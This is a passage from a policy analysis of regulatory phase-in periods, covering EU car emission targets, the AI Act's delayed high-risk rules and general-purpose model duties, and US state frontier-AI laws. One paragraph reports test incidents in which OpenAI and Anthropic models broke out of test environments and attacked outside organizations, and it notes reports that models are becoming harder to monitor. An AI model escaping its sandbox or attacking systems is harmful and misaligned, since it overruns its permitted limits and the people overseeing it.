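| Environment committee | 87.5% | 2029–2031 |

The order of events fits the charging companies' warning, but it doesn't prove that the first concession caused the later ones. Carmakers were also struggling with weak demand and stronger competition, and Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) reported heavy pressure from national governments as well as the industry.

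The committee also wants to bring back super-credits. A small electric car made in the EU would count as 1.4 cars, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026).

The committee's plan for plug-in hybrids could keep open another gap between official and real emissions. A plug-in hybrid's official rating depends on an assumption about how much of its driving uses battery power. If the owner rarely plugs it in, it burns much more fuel than the rating suggests. The committee would freeze that assumption until the end of 2029 for European-made hybrids that have an electric range of at least 120 kilometers and a device that reduces the car's power after 750 kilometers without charging. From 2030, regulators would update the assumption every year using data from real driving.

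The full Parliament expects to vote on its position in December 2026 and would then negotiate with national governments. The law still requires a 100 percent cut by 2035.

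## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: a delay days before the deadline

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and gave companies until August 2026 to meet its rules for high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring and credit. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and moved the deadline to December 2027. The main official reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

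### What the rules require

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as an elevator or a toy. The listed uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer or a bank that uses the system, has fewer duties. The table shows how the main duties apply to a tool that ranks job applicants.

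| Duty | What it means for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The vendor looks for ways the tool could harm applicants, reduces those risks and keeps checking while the tool is in use |
| Data quality | The vendor checks whether the past hiring decisions used to train the tool favored one group |
| Documentation and logs | The vendor records how it built and tested the tool, and the tool keeps a log of its operation |
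| Human oversight | The vendor makes it possible for a recruiter to overrule the ranking, and the employer gives that job to trained staff |
| Accuracy and security | The vendor measures the tool's accuracy, states it in the instructions and protects the tool against tampering |
| Information | The employer tells applicants that it is using the tool |

Before the first sale, the vendor has to assess whether the tool complies, which it can do itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside inspector.

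The Omnibus changed the dates as follows.

| Kind of system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 | None |

The phase-in period is now nearly three and a half years for the listed uses and a little over four for products. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the duties are largely unchanged. But the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and moved AI in machinery under a separate law.

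Other parts of the Act kept much shorter timetables. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since August 2, 2026. Providers whose image and text generators were already on the market got four extra months to mark their output as artificial. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed six months and Parliament three. The Omnibus also banned AI "nudification" apps, effective about four months after its entry into force.

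### How the date moved

The Act sets goals and leaves the details to technical standards. For example, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. If a company follows an official EU standard, authorities assume it complies unless they can show otherwise (a "presumption of conformity").

The Commission asked Europe's standards organizations in May 2023 to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard, on how providers should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

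In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" for two years. The Commission refused within days and kept the August 2025 start for the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. That autumn, however, it asked for comments on simplifying its digital laws and received 513 responses.

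*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that several business representatives wanted a later date for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for a delay. Small companies asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

The Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025. The Council settled its position on March 13, 2026, and Parliament followed later that month. The two failed to reach a deal in April, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported, but they reached one on May 7. Parliament approved the result on June 16, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The EU published the law on July 24, and it entered into force on July 27.

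After the May agreement, the law firm Osborne Clarke warned that the new dates would apply only if the EU adopted them before August 2. Until late July, a vendor that had stopped preparing was taking the risk that politicians would not finish in time. Finland had raised this problem in February in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). It opposed adding new topics to the negotiations because they would delay adoption, and companies needed notice well before August.

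The Commission could not postpone the high-risk dates by its own decision, as it had with the bank trading rules. Parliament and the Council had to pass an amendment, which took eight months. This requirement made postponement harder but did not prevent it. The stated reason for the delay was Europe's own lack of preparation, rather than delays in other countries as with the bank rules.

### The trigger that lawmakers rejected

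The Commission had not originally wanted fixed dates. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the duties would have started a set time after it formally decided that companies had the support they needed to comply:

start for listed uses = the earlier of (decision + 6 months) and December 2, 2027

start for products = the earlier of (decision + 12 months) and August 2, 2028

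If the Commission had made its decision on February 1, 2027, the rules for hiring tools would have started on August 1, 2027, and those for products on February 1, 2028. A decision after June 2, 2027 would not have changed the start date for hiring tools, because the backstop date would have come first.

The aim was to give companies reasonable time to meet the duties without delaying them forever. The backstop was essential because companies supply many of the experts who write European standards, and without it, slow work on the standards would have postponed the companies' own duties with no limit.

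The proposal was vague about what would count as enough support. The European Commission wrote that support "may include" standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The Commission could therefore have waited for every standard or accepted guidelines alone, and companies would have had good reason to lobby it over the choice.

Niestadt's briefing shows that industry was divided. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecom associations wanted to wait until a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, preferred fixed dates and suggested December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

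Parliament and the Council both rejected the trigger and chose those two dates. Parliament wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026). Ireland told the other member states that a fixed timeline was "essential to provide legal certainty", and Denmark also supported definite deadlines. Under the trigger, a vendor of hiring software might have had only six months' notice of when its duties would begin.

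Fixing the dates gave certainty but ruled out an earlier start, because the duties now begin on the latest dates the Commission's proposal would have allowed. If the Commission would have waited for the full set of standards before applying the duties, lawmakers probably gave up very little, since only one standard had appeared by October 2026. If it would have accepted guidelines instead, they may have given up several months of protection.

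Fixed dates also don't guarantee that the standards will arrive first. Denmark wanted guidance at least six months before the duties start. The final law only asks the Commission to have support ready "in due time" and sets firm dates for a few documents. One of these, on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, is due on September 2, 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools apply. If most standards are still missing by then, companies could repeat the argument they made in 2025.

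### A hiring tool sold in November 2027

Suppose a vendor first sells its hiring tool to a single employer on November 15, 2027. Because the sale comes before December 2, the high-risk duties don't apply to the tool unless the vendor later makes "significant changes" to its design.

According to the preamble to the Omnibus, once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical units without meeting any additional requirements. This vendor could therefore sell the same tool to 5,000 more employers in 2029, while a competitor that first sells a nearly identical tool on December 3, 2027 has to meet every duty.

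This protection is unusually generous. For a hiring tool for private employers, it has no end date. The taximeter's protection covered only the individual device, and carmakers could sell models approved before the EU's road test for only two more years.

Much depends on what counts as a significant change, which the grandfathering clause doesn't define. Orrick says the test is whether someone has "substantially modified" the system, and the preamble to the original AI Act treats the two ideas as equivalent. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

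That definition doesn't fit a grandfathered tool well. The vendor never had to carry out an initial assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to check against. An authority would have to ask whether a change affects compliance with requirements that the tool never had to meet. The table gives a plausible reading of the text.

| What the vendor does after December 2, 2027 | Likely result |
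|---|---|
| Sells an identical copy to a new employer | The tool stays outside the rules |
| Corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | The tool stays outside the rules |
| Adds a feature that scores video interviews | The vendor has to comply in full |
| Retrains the ranking on new data | Unclear, and may depend on how much the rankings change |
| Switches to a newer AI model | Unclear |

In November 2025 the Commission said it was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle some of the unclear cases. Until a regulator objects, the vendor will usually decide whether its own change was significant.

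The exemption ends on August 2, 2030 for tools intended for public authorities, such as a city's personnel office. The vendor and the city must comply by then, even if nobody has changed the tool. The rules would then protect people applying for jobs with the city, but might never protect people applying to a supermarket that uses the same old tool. It is less clear what happens if a city buys a tool that the vendor designed only for private companies.

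Because the 2030 date didn't move, the maximum wait for public-sector hiring tools fell from four years to two years and eight months. For private employers, the postponement exempted more tools from the duties. The original timetable would have exempted only tools first sold before August 2, 2026. Tools first sold in the following 16 months are now exempt too, for as long as vendors keep the design unchanged. The law firm CMS wrote in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) that the new timing doesn't reduce obligations or core safeguards. That is true of the text, but the delay could permanently remove the safeguards for these tools.

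### The incentive to sell early

Truck companies that wanted to avoid the 2007 engine standard had to buy every extra truck before the deadline. A vendor of hiring AI needs only one sale before its deadline, so avoidance is much cheaper. It is also harder to detect, because it wouldn't cause a surge in sales like the one before the truck standard.

The vendor must keep the design unchanged afterwards, which becomes more expensive as competitors improve their tools. According to Niestadt, the Commission first estimated that complying with the Act would cost a company at most €10,000, but later said that several costs could be higher.

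If an outdated tool loses the vendor €1,000 of profit a month, avoiding a €10,000 compliance cost is worth ten months of frozen design, and avoiding a €100,000 cost is worth more than eight years. The monthly loss and the higher cost are invented, but freezing is more attractive when compliance is expensive and competition is slow. However, large employers may refuse to buy a tool without proper documentation, whatever its legal status.

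Worse, the rule can discourage repairs. If a vendor discovers that its tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, fixing this may require a new ranking method, which could count as a significant change and trigger all the high-risk duties. A vendor that ignores the problem keeps its exemption from the AI Act, although it may still be breaking discrimination law.

All of this is a prediction from the wording of the law. The deadline is still a year away, so vendors have no reason to rush yet. Any early releases would probably come in the autumn of 2027. Some vendors may have hurried to sell before the old deadline in August 2026, but early sales alone wouldn't show whether the law was the reason.

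### Were the rules unusable without standards?

Industry and the Commission had a reasonable case for delay. Without standards, each vendor has to decide what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and authorities in 27 countries may disagree. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to prepare for this, but a small one may have to guess. Several governments were also late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks were glad of the extra time.

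Still, EU product law can apply without standards, as the Commission says in its guide to product rules. Without them, compliance is more expensive and less certain, but not impossible. The Commission also cited delays in approving outside inspectors, which are a serious obstacle for makers of medical devices but not for a hiring vendor that assesses its own tool. The case for delay was therefore stronger for products than for hiring and credit tools, yet the hiring and credit tools got the longer extension.

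The Commission didn't carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no real policy options to compare. Niestadt notes that some stakeholders rejected the Commission's argument, and that its own guidelines require an assessment when it has a choice between options. The Commission clearly had a choice, since it proposed a trigger that lawmakers replaced with fixed dates. It could also have kept the 2026 date for the duties that depend least on standards, such as telling applicants about the tool.

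Before the proposal was published, civil society groups, trade unions and public interest advocates called on the Commission in a public letter to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act and other digital rights laws. The consumer organization BEUC later criticized the delay and said the package went far beyond targeted changes. These groups are right that the people affected have little control over their exposure. A job applicant usually can't choose which software an employer uses, or see why it ranked them low.

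The campaigners did get their way on registration. The AI Act required providers to register a system in the EU database even if they had concluded that it wasn't high-risk because it did only a narrow or procedural task. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement. Civil society groups asked lawmakers in February 2026 to keep it, and data protection authorities and doctors' representatives agreed. The final law keeps it in a simpler form.

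Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the Omnibus from the opposite side, saying that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing this. If Raposo is right, companies will find the rules just as hard to meet in December 2027, even with a full set of standards.

The delay was also unfair to companies that had prepared. A vendor that was ready in August 2026 now has to compete for 16 more months with vendors that have spent nothing on compliance. Volvo was in a similar position when the EU relaxed its 2025 carbon dioxide target. The vendor's work is still useful, because the duties are mostly the same and, as Lewis Silkin notes, compliance takes considerable time to build. But the Commission had encouraged early compliance through a voluntary program, the AI Pact, and then postponed the deadline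 that made early compliance worthwhile. Companies may take the December 2027 date less seriously as a result.

### What protects people in the meantime

Other laws still apply to these systems. Employers can't discriminate by sex, ethnicity, age, disability or religion, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and generally lets that person ask for human review. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Medical devices and other regulated products must still meet their own safety rules. The AI Act's early bans also apply, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces.

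Most of these laws help a job applicant only after something has gone wrong. An applicant who suspects discrimination has to find out that the employer used a tool and then gather evidence about how it works. The high-risk rules would make the vendor look for bias before selling the tool and keep records that an authority could inspect. The European Commission says existing law provides some protection but is "insufficient" for the specific problems of AI. The Omnibus lets vendors use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias when strictly necessary, but it doesn't require them to test.

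It is too early to measure the harm from the delay. The delay has had legal effect only since August 2, 2026, and in these first four months it has affected only new or significantly changed systems, because the original law already exempted older ones. The harm will also be hard to measure later, since rejected applicants rarely know how a tool ranked them and exempt vendors don't have to keep the records that would show it.

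The Commission's proposal overlooks the people whom vendors and employers assess before the Act's requirements for AI systems apply. The Commission argues that the changes should not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they leave those requirements intact.

By a rough calculation, if an unfair rejection for a job or a loan costs a person €2,000, the delay would cost more than it saves if the duties would have prevented somewhere between 34,000 and 102,000 such rejections. That isn't many in a union of about 450 million people, but nobody knows how many the duties would prevent. The total would have to include later decisions by grandfathered tools, so it could keep growing long after December 2027.

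## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models: duties first, fines later

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, separately from hiring tools and other high-risk systems. Duties for the models' developers began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them until a year later. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list three dates, which the Digital Omnibus did not change.

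| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Developers must comply for every new model they put on the EU market |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can demand information, test models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines |
| August 2, 2027 | Developers must also comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 |

A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers had less than 14 months between the Act's adoption and their first duties for new models, and they have just over three years for older ones.

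### What developers have to do

The duties below come from the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces them.

| Duty | Which models | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | All | The AI Office, if it asks |
| Explain the model to companies that build on it | All | Those companies |
| Follow a copyright policy | All | Nobody outside has to |
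| Publish a summary of the training data | All | Everyone |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk only | The AI Office |
| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Protect the model against theft and misuse | Systemic risk only | The AI Office |

Developers who release a model under a free and open license can skip the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

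A model falls into the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes it for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the total, C:

C = N·L·H·U, or for many language models C ≈ 6·P·D

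N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's top speed, and U is the share of that speed the chip reaches. P is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of word fragments in its training data. If 10,000 chips each run at 40 percent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they cross the threshold in 29 days. A model with 100 billion adjustable values crosses it after training on about 17 trillion word fragments.

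The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the duty to notify can arise before training ends. A developer may argue that its model lacks such capabilities, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't have the model excluded from the class by citing its safeguards.

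The numerical threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated quickly. It dates from 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission for an update, but it had not committed to one. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission had made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026 but had postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk.

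The threshold can also miss capable models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the guidelines let the developer exclude the computing that went into the large model from the small model's total. The small model can inherit much of the large one's ability and still fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can place such a model in the systemic-risk class by a separate decision, but only after identifying it.

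### The code of practice

The high-risk rules had no finished standards when their original deadline approached. For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice as a stopgap. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began.

Signing the code is voluntary. When setting a fine, the Commission may count a signatory's commitments in the company's favor. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more questions. The code doesn't give signatories the presumption of conformity that an official standard would.

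By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code, along with about 20 others. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Under the code's safety chapter, signatories that develop the most advanced models confidentially send the AI Office a framework explaining how they manage risk and a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish safety frameworks, but they were doing so before the code existed, so their publication is little evidence of the code's effect.

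Some of the code was still unclear more than a year later. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* offered a legal analysis and a checklist for the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The code divides this responsibility into four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it was done properly.

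### A year without fines

The Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year, even if they hadn't carried out every commitment. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the office's approach in this period very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so it saw this from their side. But Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official from the office complained in March 2026 that the larger developers hesitated to share information, including the mandatory training summary.

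That summary is the best test of how developers behaved because it is the one document everyone can see. A new model's summary is due by the time the model reaches the EU market (Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*). In December 2025 the campaign group Open Future looked for summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models. It found nothing meaningful, only very brief descriptions from OpenAI and Google in the documents that accompany their models (Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025)).

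OpenAI's filings suggest that it treated the start of fines as the deadline that mattered. It released GPT-5.2 in the EU on December 11, 2025, but the first version of the model's training-content summary is dated July 30, 2026, more than seven months late (OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026)). GPT-5.5 reached the market on April 23, 2026, and the first version of its summary is dated July 29, more than three months late (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026)). Both summaries are dated within the last five days before fines became possible.

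Other developers were also late. Before enforcement began, Maynard, who tracks the filings on a personal blog, found that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not used the official template. xAI filed in July 2026. When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the Irish research group AIAL assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). By then Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for individual models, while Google covered whole families of models with one document.

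The Commission published its template only days before the duty began. That could explain a delay in the autumn of 2025, but not why a company would release a model that December and wait until the end of July to describe its data.

Large banks, by contrast, met their new capital targets years early, probably in part because investors could charge weak banks more to borrow. Open Future and AIAL noticed that developers' summaries were missing, but neither group could penalize a late developer. ChatGPT users also lose nothing obvious if OpenAI publishes a summary in July instead of December, whereas investors can lose money if they misjudge a bank's capital.

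Investors would also have learned little about safety from the summaries. They describe where training data came from, which matters mainly to copyright holders, and Maynard notes that the figures are unaudited and come in broad size bands. The documents about dangerous capabilities went to the AI Office in confidence. Companies that build on a model receive technical information about it, which they have a commercial reason to want, but they can't see whether the developer has met its systemic-risk duties. So a developer that took those duties seriously in 2025 had no standard measure it could use to prove this to customers.

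The year may still have been useful in ways outsiders can't see. Developers could draft documents and ask the AI Office what it wanted, and the Commission needed time as well. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the procedural rules for evaluating models on July 20, 2026, which was only 13 days before its powers began.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

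The AI Office began enforcement with more help and more staff. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser, and channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Before the office's enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported a new team of 38. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

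On August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the recipients (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, according to Mätzler.

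The office then had two incidents to deal with. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. On September 11 a Commission spokesperson said developers should "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

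The office asked both companies for details because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office asked for more details in November, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

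*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. By December 6 it had not announced any formal proceeding, compulsory model evaluation or fine.

Any case would have to settle whether the Act applies to a model in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised this question. The Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses for research before putting them on the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its main training run, and its developer must manage systemic risk throughout. The guidelines also count cyberattacks related to a model among the serious incidents that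 a developer must report.

If the model that escaped was a later version of one already on sale, the Commission has a fairly strong argument. If it was entirely new, the research exemption is a better defense, and duties that depend on a market release would have started too late to cover the incident.

In an open letter, Pour Demain, two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to use its full powers. According to Uuk, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims about, for example, computing use and test results.

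### Models released before August 2025

Developers have until August 2027 to make their older models comply. Most of the leading ones will be retired before then. The retirement dates below come from the developers' announcements and apply to their own services. Cloud companies that resell a model sometimes keep it available longer.

| Model | Developer | First release | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
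| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | February 2024 | September 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | October 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | February 2026, from ChatGPT only |

All four withdrawals came before the Commission could fine anyone, and at least about a year and a half before the 2027 deadline. For the first three models, the grace period worked as a nearly complete exemption. GPT-4o is less clear, because OpenAI kept it available to other companies' software after removing it from ChatGPT.

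The duties for older models are also lighter. Developers don't have to retrain these models to undo past choices if that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, and they may leave gaps in the training summary if they explain why.

A two-year exemption could have tempted developers to rush to release models before August 2025, as truck companies rushed to buy old engines. OpenAI evidently saw little value in the exemption, since it released GPT-5 on August 7, five days after the exemption closed. Missing it had little consequence for the company because there would be no fines for a year.

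Developers can also train an old model further without losing its 2027 deadline. The Commission's draft guidelines would have allowed a developer's own changes to create a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The final version treats everything a developer builds on one main training run as the same model, with the same deadline. Suppose a company finished a main training run in 2024, sold the result that year and released a much more capable version from the same run in 2026. On a literal reading, the new version has until August 2027 to comply, even though it may be more dangerous than a wholly new model that had to comply at once.

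This is the opposite of the rule for a hiring tool, which can lose its exemption through a significant change but may otherwise keep it forever. One benefit of the Commission's broad definition is that a developer can't treat its risk assessment as finished when it releases a model. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could read the Act differently. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which training run a new version came from, although OpenAI states in its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 that neither modifies an earlier model.

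Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to do so. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which much less training quickly changed what a downloadable model could do.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since July 2024, shows how high this bar is. It has 405 billion adjustable values, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion word fragments, so the Commission's formula gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the systemic-risk threshold. Someone who removed its safeguards would count as a developer only if they used another 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about five weeks on the 10,000 chips in the earlier example. Removing safeguards normally takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

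Meta can stop offering the model, and the Commission can order a recall, but neither can delete the copies on other people's computers. People could still be using Llama when the 2027 deadline arrives, so the deadline matters more for it than for the models in the table. From that date, Meta will have to keep assessing and reducing the risks of a model whose existing copies it can't change.

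## AI laws with short lead times, and Colorado's delayed one

California gave the developers of the most advanced AI models three months to prepare for its safety law, SB 53, which took effect on schedule. Colorado gave companies more than 20 months to prepare for its law on AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions, then postponed the law and replaced it before anyone had to comply.

The table lists AI laws by the gap between signature and application. For China and South Korea, the gap runs from official publication.

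| Law | Main duties | Covered firms | Gap | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | Control output, use lawful training data, register services | Companies offering generative AI to the public | 1 month (July to August 2023) | No fine of their own; penalties under older laws |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | Frontier developers; framework only above $500 million in revenue | 3 months (September 2025 to January 2026) | $1 million per violation |
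| Illinois's SB 315, first stage | File company details, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Frontier developers; filing only above $500 million in revenue | 6 months (July 2026 to January 2027) | $1,000 a day for not filing; $1 million, then $3 million, for not reporting incidents |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Inform people about automated decisions, keep records | Companies that build or use tools for important decisions | 7½ months (May 2026 to January 2027) | $20,000 per violation |
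| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | 12 months (December 2025 to January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Label AI output, manage the risks of high-impact systems | Companies offering AI in South Korea | 12 months (January 2025 to January 2026) | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a pause of at least a year |
| Illinois's SB 315, second stage | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | 18 months (July 2026 to January 2028) | $1 million, then $3 million |
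| Colorado's 2024 law | Take reasonable care against discrimination, assess impacts every year | Companies that build or use high-risk AI | 20 months planned; never applied | $20,000 per violation |

### California: duties that developers had mostly met

SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

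The duties depend on a developer's size, as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident, such as an AI-assisted weapons attack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

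Three months was enough mainly because the largest developers had already done most of the work needed to comply. The legislature found that publishing such frameworks was already an industry practice, although not every developer reported consistently. A developer can also put the required information in its system card, a document on a model's tests and limits that it would usually publish anyway. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025, shortly before the duties began.

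The harder duty is to follow the framework. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety promises mostly risked its reputation, but now California's attorney general can sue. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the model lacked safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

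Because the dispute was about the company's own wording, it shows a weakness in this kind of law. A developer that makes precise promises is easier to sue than one that makes vague ones. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that several developers' frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" consult outside experts.

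Outsiders know much less about what developers have filed privately. California's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports or the summaries about internal use. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must produce yearly reports on incidents, but only with anonymized and combined information. Until then, the public can't check how many incidents developers have reported.

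The $1 million penalty is also small. It equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, while the EU's maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is at least 3 percent.

### New York: similar duties, nine months' more notice

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said the legislature had agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the law much closer to California's. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

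Morrison Foerster notes that the January 2027 date gives developers more time to assess the revised law. The largest developers hardly need that time, because they have had to meet similar duties in California since January 2026. New York's own need to prepare probably explains the date better. Hochul signed the final version only on March 27, 2026, and it gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office will also receive developers' safety reports, which the original bill would have sent to the attorney general (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

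New York had also considered audits. The NYU Stern Center says negotiators quietly removed them after months of heavy industry influence.

### Why Illinois waits until 2028 for audits

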